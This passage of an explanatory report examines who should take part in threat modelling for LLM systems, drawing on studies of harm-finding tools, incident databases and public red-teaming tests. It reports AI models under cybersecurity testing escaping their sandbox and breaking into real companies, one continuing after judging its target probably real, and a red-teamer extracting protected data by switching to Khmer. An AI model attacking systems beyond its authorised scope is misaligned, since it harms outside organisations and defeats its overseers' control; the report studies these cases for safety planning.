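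The chatbot groups with AI also felt less anxious and more in control. They were more comfortable using the chatbot themselves or recommending it to a friend, averaging 2.74 out of 5 compared with 1.97 for the other groups. Govers and colleagues treat these changes as improvements, which may be too generous because nobody had tried the remedies, and a reviewer should feel more comfortable with a product only if they work. The kidney groups showed no significant change in these feelings.

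### Judgements from people outside the team

A team can also ask people who never attend its meetings, as Tantalaki and colleagues did to fill in their ethical matrix. For each combination of a stakeholder and a bias, they used GPT-4 to help write a vignette, a short story that puts the reader in that stakeholder's position. The stories covered disease diagnosis and hiring, each with four stakeholders: the patient or job applicant, marginalised groups of patients or applicants, the developer, and the organisation using the system.

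The judges were 251 students at two European universities, mostly aged 18 to 25 and mostly from science and technology courses. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two vignettes and chose up to two harms from a list for each. GPT-4 answered the same questions. Tantalaki and colleagues pooled its answers with the students' and didn't compare them, so readers can't see whether the model and the students agreed. (The paper gives the number of vignettes as 40 in one place and 15 in another. The number of answers fits 30, with a single story covering both a patient or applicant and the corresponding social group.)

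The results describe differences the students imagined between the roles in the stories. For individual patients, damage to health and well-being was the most common choice, or tied for it, under every bias, chosen by between 47 and 80 per cent of judges. For marginalised groups of patients, stereotyping was the most common choice under four of the five biases. The questionnaire partly produced this contrast, because its question about groups had a separate list of harms, such as stereotyping and erasure. In hiring, 72 per cent of judges thought an applicant would lose opportunities if developers had tested the system on unrepresentative data. For developers, the most common worry about a badly deployed hiring system was losing control of it.

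Tantalaki and colleagues also tested whether the choice of harms varied with the type of bias within each role, but not whether the roles differed from one another. Of the eight results, only the one for marginalised groups of patients met the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Four others met a looser threshold of 0.10, and the researchers call results near it tentative.

One of the links that passed this screening connects unrepresentative training data with "technology-facilitated violence" against the developer of a hiring system. Only 12 per cent of judges, about two people, chose this harm, and the researchers say that some students chose violence when the story contained none. The study also didn't compare vignettes with a simpler method, so it can't show whether they reveal more than a conversation with patients would. A clinic could still borrow the format and give the stories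 to its own patients, who would judge a patient's position much better than students imagining it.

### What a longer list means

The tools usually produced longer lists of harms, but someone can lengthen a list by splitting one harm into three or adding unlikely ones. Three of the studies therefore also asked people to rate each harm.

| Study | Who rated the harms | Agreement between raters | Likelihood | Severity |
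|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of them authors, with three rating each harm | Kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity | No significant difference between the plug-in and the guide | No significant difference |
| Wu and colleagues | Two of the authors | Kappa of 0.64 and 0.51 before they discussed their differences | Median of 3.25 with both aids and 2 with Google Docs, out of 4 | No significant difference |
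| Govers and colleagues, chatbot | Five people recruited online for each idea | Kendall's W of 0.71 for the study as a whole | 4.83 with AI and 4.40 without, out of 7 | 3.56 with AI and 3.30 without, out of 5 |
| Govers and colleagues, kidney system | As for the chatbot | As for the chatbot | 4.88 with AI and 4.99 without, not significant | 3.51 with AI and 3.53 without, not significant |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Kendall's W also runs from 0 to 1, but the two scales aren't directly comparable.

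Wang and colleagues conclude that the plug-in helped people identify more harms, of the same quality. But their raters hardly agreed about which harms were likely or severe, so the study would probably have missed a real difference in quality. The two raters in the study by Wu and colleagues agreed much more and didn't know which tool each harm came from, which makes the higher likelihood ratings more credible. Even so, likelihood ratings favour harms that raters can easily imagine. Someone who has never met a patient hiding from a former partner may rate her case as unlikely.

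The raters' background is also a problem for the kidney system results. Govers and colleagues chose raters who worked in law or AI engineering, who may not recognise a good idea about transplants. The researchers suggest that AI assistance was less useful for this system because the subject needs deeper expertise. That is plausible, but the raters' lack of expertise could also have hidden an improvement.

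More fundamentally, each rating is an opinion about something that hasn't happened. A better measure would be recall, the share of harms that occur that the team had foreseen. Precision is the share of listed harms that occur. Suppose the clinic's assistant causes five serious harms in its first year. One team listed six possible harms and foresaw three of the five. Another team used an AI tool and listed 18, but foresaw the same three. Recall is 60 per cent for both teams, but precision is 50 per cent for the first and 17 per cent for the second. The clinic would also have had to examine 12 more items, which could take time away from the three that later occurred.

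Wu and colleagues adapted their scenarios from real incidents that had received a lot of press coverage, and made sure the participants didn't know them. They could therefore have measured something close to recall by checking how many reviewers predicted what had actually gone wrong, but they measured only the number of harms and their likelihood and severity.

Finding a harm doesn't fix it either. In this experiment, developers wrote plans and reviewers raised objections, but the study didn't measure whether anyone changed a plan. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not readily accept such feedback, and one designer wondered who in their organisation would want a tool that looks for faults. Some of the Chinese companies whose red teamers gave interviews had managers who wanted fewer findings before a release, but the experiment had no such manager. It is encouraging that a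 participant in the study by Wang and colleagues said the harms would make them reconsider developing the feature, although the product was imaginary.

### Comparisons of team make-up

A limited search found no controlled comparison of threat-modelling sessions with and without product owners, users or ethicists, for LLM systems or for ordinary software. Several studies are similar, but each varies something other than who takes part or is still only planned.

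*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) is a case study of two industrial teams that analysed threats, one using STRIDE and the other a variant called eSTRIDE. Each team had a facilitator, security expertise and a domain expert who had worked for the organisation for about ten years. The researchers deliberately kept expertise comparable across the teams, which was sensible for comparing techniques but meant that neither team worked without a domain expert.

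Some planned experiments study the people who analyse threats. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) is a plan to relate the gender, nationality and academic background of computer science students to the assumptions they make when they analyse threats. The study could show that analysts with different backgrounds make different assumptions, but all of them would be computer science students. *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (2022) is also an experimental plan, so it doesn't yet provide evidence for mixed teams.

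Another plan, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), describes a study of how people check whether security threats are valid. In the plan, the experts who carry out threat modelling are developers, software architects and security specialists, and a sample with that kind of background counts as representative. If researchers usually define participants this way, that would help explain why nobody has measured what a nurse or product owner adds.

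A comparison also needs a way to tell a good threat model from a bad one, and practitioners rarely have one. In *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021), a study of systems in which software controls physical equipment, most participants used no quality assurance for their threat models and relied on the skill of the expert who made them. The study also found that experts from control systems and IT approached the work differently. This makes it plausible that job background affects a review, though it doesn't show which background finds more real threats.

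### An experiment on who should take part

To answer the question, researchers would have to vary the people and keep the system, the tools and the time the same. Suppose many teams of four review the clinic's assistant before launch, each with the same diagram, the same questions and two hours. A purely technical team has two security engineers, a machine-learning engineer and a software architect. In the other teams, a product owner, a patient or an ethicist replaces one of the security engineers. Team size stays at four because a larger team might list more harms whatever its members' jobs.

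Researchers can't randomly choose who is a patient or an engineer, but they can recruit a pool of people for each role and randomly assign them to teams. Without random assignment, the most enthusiastic engineers might volunteer to work with patients and make the mixed teams look better.

The researchers would store the lists before launch and record failures for a year. Besides collecting complaints, they would need to inspect a random sample of messages and telephone some patients, because the man whose chest pain led to a routine appointment may never learn that a fluent writer would have received faster help. People who didn't know which team had written each list would then match the predictions to the failures. The main measure would be the share of serious failures that each team had foreseen. Precision would be harder to measure, since a predicted harm that doesn't occur within a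 year may still be a real risk.

Keeping the lists secret raises an ethical problem. If a team predicts that the assistant will recommend ibuprofen to someone on a blood thinner, the clinic needs to know so it can prevent this, but fixing the fault would make the prediction look false. An independent safety officer could read every list before launch and try to reproduce the dangerous failures in a test copy of the assistant. The clinic would fix those that occurred, and the researchers would count them as correct predictions.

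A cheaper version would use systems that other organisations have already run, and whose failures they recorded but never published. Teams would receive the original designs, and the researchers would have results within weeks. Famous incidents would be less suitable, especially if the teams used AI. Wu and colleagues checked that their participants didn't know the incidents behind the scenarios, but those incidents may have been in the training data of GPT-4, which generated the personas. The cheaper version would miss any harm that the organisations hadn't noticed.

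The experiment would need many teams, because the members of a team influence each other and the team therefore counts as one observation. Suppose technical teams foresee 40 per cent of serious failures on average and teams with a patient foresee 50 per cent. Suppose also that the standard deviation among teams of the same kind is 15 percentage points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of teams of each kind is roughly

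n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 10² ≈ 35.3

The researchers would therefore need 36 teams of each kind, or 288 people for this comparison alone. If the true difference were 20 points, nine or ten teams of each kind would be enough. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that three groups of each kind are too few for a reliable comparison. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with other systems, since a patient's knowledge might help a lot with a clinic's assistant but very little with a tool that writes code.

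A final stage could test whether the findings lead to repairs. Each team would get two weeks of a programmer's time to fix the harms it had listed, and testers would then check which failures remained. A team with a product owner might find no more harms than a technical team but fix more of them, for example by dropping automatic bookings instead of trying to make them safe.

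## What incidents and public tests show

Until somebody runs such an experiment, a clinic can learn from harm AI systems have already caused and from public tests in which outsiders look for faults. Both help show whom a system can hurt, but they are weaker evidence of who should review it, because journalists covering a failure seldom mention who took part in the threat modelling.

### Whom reported incidents harmed

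In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They took the reports from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, where people submit incidents and reviewers check them. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

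Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident they recorded the kind of output, up to two groups that suffered, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. If a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered, they assumed someone had. In one case a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the researchers assumed the decision was wrong.

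Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not chosen to interact with the system. Harms to autonomy, the most common type, affected these outsiders in all but one case. Damage to reputation was the only type that mainly affected users, developers and the organisations deploying the system. The next table shows what the incidents typically involved.

| Type of harm | Common cause | Typical incidents |
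|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Malicious use | Impersonation of executives, celebrities and private individuals |
| Political and economic | Malicious use | Fake images or recordings of politicians, voters or events |
| Psychological | Malicious use | Pornographic images of someone who didn't know about them |
| Financial and business | Malicious use | Scams, fraud and extortion |
| Human rights and civil liberties | Hallucination | Invented legal cases presented in court |
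| Privacy and security | Problematic data collection | Developers collecting personal data from the internet |
| Societal and cultural | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | AI output replacing artists' work, students cheating |

Li and colleagues also counted the causes. The percentages below are shares of the 499 incidents and add up to more than 100 because an incident could have several causes.

| Cause | Incidents | Share |
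|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Problematic data collection and use | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination | 56 | 11% |
| Output that doesn't suit the context | 36 | 7% |
| Poor training data | 25 | 5% |
| Improper use, such as unchecked output in professional work | 23 | 5% |
| Weak resistance to adversarial prompts | 19 | 4% |
| Failure of safety guardrails | 13 | 3% |
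| Five other causes | 2 to 7 each | About 1% or less each |

The finding about outsiders depends heavily on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Deepfakes usually hurt the person shown rather than their maker. A clinic's assistant that drafts replies can't do much harm of this kind. Text systems accounted for 219 of the incidents, and hallucination was a prominent cause of these, so the clinic's own patients may be at greater risk than the overall result suggests.

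The court cases most closely resemble the clinic's situation. A lawyer asked a chatbot for precedents, the chatbot invented some, and the lawyer submitted them without checking. Li and colleagues coded such cases as both hallucination and improper use, because the harm required both. A nurse would make the same mistake by approving the reply about ibuprofen without opening the patient's record.

One coding rule may inflate the share of outsiders. When an incident caused more than two harms, the researchers kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the group affected. They would therefore tend to keep a harm to society over a harm to a single user.

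In contrast, an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, and an earlier study of speech generators supports this explanation. But Velázquez and colleagues had an LLM classify their incidents, so some of the difference may come from the methods. A team should probably not use either study's proportions to predict whom its own product will harm.

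### What public reports leave out

Li and colleagues don't claim their incidents are representative. Journalists and readers easily understand a story about a faked celebrity, so such cases probably reach the databases more often than cases of badly cleaned data. Companies have little reason to publish faults they find during development, and employees who use a chatbot against the rules tend to hide it. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harm that builds up over months, such as the loss of critical thinking from over-reliance.

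*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children and AI, has the same limitation. Its counts show how often something appears in public reports, which favour sudden events that can lead to a court case or a clear news story. Private harms and harms that people have come to see as normal appear less often.

In the clinic example, the violent former partner might make the news if he attacked the woman at the hospital. The case of the man with chest pain would probably never appear in a database, because nobody noticed that anything had gone wrong. A product owner who ranked threats by the number of public incidents would therefore put the chest pain case near the bottom only because nobody had reported it.

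The same caution applies to prompt injection. Only 19 of the 499 incidents involved weak resistance to adversarial prompts, yet security specialists treat prompt injection as a leading threat. They may be overestimating it, but some attacks may go unreported, because an attacker who copies a patient's letter has good reason to hide it. Many of the incidents also happened before assistants could routinely act through tools. Li and colleagues hope that confidential reporting will fill some of these gaps, and mention a repository that MITRE, a US research organisation, is developing.

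### Models under test that entered outside systems

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. It had started reviewing its test runs after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review of 141,006 runs, in six of which a model had reached the internet and gained access to real systems.

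The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises against fictional companies in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

In the most serious case, Irregular had given the fictional target the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company the model had no information about. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

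Meta and Google later confirmed similar breaches, but gave much less detail. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's brief statement. Google confirmed its breach in September, after a newspaper had found out about it.

| Company | What happened to outsiders | What the company blamed | Did it describe a misunderstanding between teams? |
|---|---|---|---|
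| Anthropic | Models entered three organisations and obtained credentials and access to live data | Open internet access, due to a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" with Irregular | Yes |
| Meta | A model exploited a weakness in one outside service | A misconfiguration by Irregular | No |
| Google | A model entered three companies, without harming them according to Google | The company didn't publicly single out a culprit, but said it had changed its testing process with Irregular | No |

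Anthropic's account shows that one team misunderstood another, but not what each believed. Irregular may have thought Anthropic wanted a connection, or each side may have expected the other to close it. Anthropic also says neither side knew about the misconfiguration until the review, which makes "misunderstanding" harder to interpret. Irregular blamed "human oversight" and said it had provided the access unintentionally, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

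The missing knowledge was whether a particular machine could reach the internet, which someone with technical skills could have checked. Both sides employed security specialists, so this was not a case of engineers failing to understand a nurse or a product owner.

Anthropic lists several measures that might have prevented the breaches or made them less likely. Staff could have tested every route to the internet before starting, watched the logs as the tests ran, and reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards. They could also have specified in the instructions which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own, although it regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

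The models' behaviour still mattered. The oldest of the three identified its target as probably a real company and continued the attack. The second reasoned that it might be on the real internet but then wrongly concluded that it was not. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this progression encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Google says its model stopped in all three cases.

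These disclosures should not count as independent evidence that such accidents are common. OpenAI has also reported that a misconfigured test run by Irregular gave its models internet access. In September Irregular confirmed that the breaches were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. A database that counted each company's announcement separately would make one faulty arrangement look like a widespread problem. Still, the shared fault affected customers of four large AI companies, which is a good reason to examine suppliers in a threat model.

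The case also shows how much harm the public record can miss. Irregular says it told the companies in late July, but the public learned about Google's incidents only in mid-September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had decided not to announce them because they had caused the companies no harm. Google did tell the companies, but it rated the harm itself. The companies might disagree with that rating, since they presumably had to change passwords and check what the model had accessed.

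Even published incidents can be poorly documented. The OECD's monitor has two entries on Meta's breach, both with AI-written summaries. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered another company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred. Meta declined to give more detail about what its model did, according to an NPR interview published by WUWM (2026), so readers can't tell which entry is right. This supports Li and colleagues' decision to use databases that people review.

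A critic made a similar complaint about Irregular's own account, telling The Record that an outside reader could not disprove anything in it. The account includes no dates for the corrective measures and no names of the people responsible for them. Irregular and its customers mostly agree on what happened, but all of them had reasons to present the failure as a simple mistake that they had since corrected.

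### Tests open to the public

A company's own red team decides what to look for and usually chooses any outside experts who help. Public red teaming is open to a wider range of people. In a well-known early exercise in August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from several companies misbehave.

Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has since run several such tests with government bodies. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that company testers may be too alike and may favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would choose. Several of them belong to Humane Intelligence, so they have a stake in the method.

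In September and October 2024, 457 people enrolled in an online test in ARIA, a pilot evaluation by the US standards institute NIST. Any adult living in the United States could apply. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser invent facts, and a television guide reveal spoilers. Each task stood in for something more serious, with spoilers, for example, representing private or dangerous information.

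The 30 highest scorers could then join a test of office software at a security conference. They came from varied backgrounds, but the organisers had selected them for their skill at breaking chatbots, so they did not represent ordinary users. Kennedy and colleagues describe both events but don't report how many attacks succeeded or compare the findings with those of a company's red team.

The NIST pilot did compare different ways of testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST tested applications with prompts written in advance, with red teamers, and with people who used them for everyday purposes. Annotators read the conversations, and the human testers also answered questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the results into risk scores, where 10 is the worst, and published three examples:

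| Application | Prepared prompts | Red teamers | Everyday users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns that scores for different applications are not comparable, so only scores in the same row of the table can be compared. No testing method scored highest for every application. The prepared prompts produced the lowest score for two applications and by far the highest for the meal planner, where they included requests on behalf of people with a nut allergy or coeliac disease. Perhaps the prompt writers had considered diets that few of the volunteers followed. These differences are only hints, because each row covers just one application and the scores for human testers include questionnaire answers that prepared prompts can't provide.

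Everyday users also disagreed with the annotators who read their conversations. The travel adviser's risk score was 1.67 based on users' answers and 3.06 based on annotators' answers. The gap was similar for the meal planner (2.03 and 3.56). For the television guide, users saw more risk than the annotators did (5.00 and 3.58). This may be because a viewer notices a spoiler at once, whereas a traveller may not know that a bus route doesn't exist.

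### Singapore's multilingual tests

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, worked with Humane Intelligence to test LLMs for cultural bias. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), an "exploit" is a biased answer that a participant flagged and a trained annotator accepted.

| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
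| Participants | 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies | 308 |
| Countries | 9 | 7 |
| Answers flagged | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Exploits accepted | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |

Annotators accepted almost the same share from both groups. This might mean that the online participants recognised bias as reliably as the invited experts, but the two groups worked under different conditions and had participants from different countries.

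IMDA started from a common set of bias questions written for the United States and, before the test began, asked the expert participants which kinds of bias mattered most in their own countries. The Indian group put caste first, a category the American set does not include. The Vietnamese group pointed out that people in their country are often prejudiced against the young because they associate age with wisdom. South Korean participants described assumptions about people from particular regions.

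This is the best example in these public tests of outsiders adding something that an existing technical tool had missed. No team of machine-learning specialists tried to list biases in the same countries, so it is not a controlled comparison. An Indian engineer would surely have thought of caste too. The result therefore supports including people who know the setting, whatever their profession.

IMDA concludes that bias is "not uncommon in everyday use" because the testers played ordinary users and found 86 per cent of the in-person exploits with a single message. But the scoring rewarded short exchanges and allowed at most three messages, which made a high figure almost inevitable. Participants also earned points for finding bias, whereas ordinary users are usually trying to do something else. The exercise shows that the models could easily produce biased answers, but not how often they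 would in normal use.

Regional languages accounted for 69 per cent of the in-person exploits and English for 31 per cent. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the result.

In a second challenge in 2026, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). One participant needed 58 different attempts over more than an hour to get the information in English, but got it from the same application immediately in Khmer, Cambodia's main language. This is a single case, and if the participant started in English, that practice may have helped. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, the full report concludes more generally that protection is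 weaker in regional languages.

The clinic's team had discussed language as a matter of fairness, because the assistant might underestimate how serious the symptoms of a patient with little English were. Language is also a security concern, because if the assistant's protections are weaker in his language, someone could use that language to extract other people's details. A security engineer who tests only in English would miss the leak, and a bilingual receptionist could help look for it.

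### People and organisations to add to a threat model

The incidents are good evidence that a threat model should include people who never use the system. For the clinic, these include the children and elderly parents whose records the assistant reads when a relative writes, as well as strangers a mistake could affect. For example, if the clinic tests appointment reminders with invented patients, a made-up telephone number may belong to a real person, just as a made-up company name in Anthropic's test matched a real company.

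The threat model should also include suppliers and testing partners, as possible sources of harm and as people to question. The clinic could show its model provider the data-flow diagram and agree in writing on who controls each external connection. Two teams can each assume that the other has closed a connection, and adding another security engineer to one team may not reveal the mistake.

None of this evidence shows that including these people would have prevented the incidents. Li and colleagues had no information about who attended the developers' reviews, and no comparison group of similar systems with more varied reviewers. The public tests found faults in finished products, but the published figures don't show how many of them developers fixed.

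Many of the incidents would probably have happened even with wider participation. Some of the image tools that Li and colleagues describe exist to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. The makers of these tools knew whom they would hurt, so they would have learned nothing they needed to know from meeting the victims. Stopping such tools probably requires legal or technical restrictions.

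Anthropic could not have invited the companies that its models entered to the planning meeting, because nobody knew which ones they would be. Someone at the meeting could have spoken for outsiders and asked what would happen if a model reached a real company. But the staff believed that the models had no internet access, so they would probably have answered that it couldn't happen. The question would have helped only if somebody had then tested whether the models could reach the internet.
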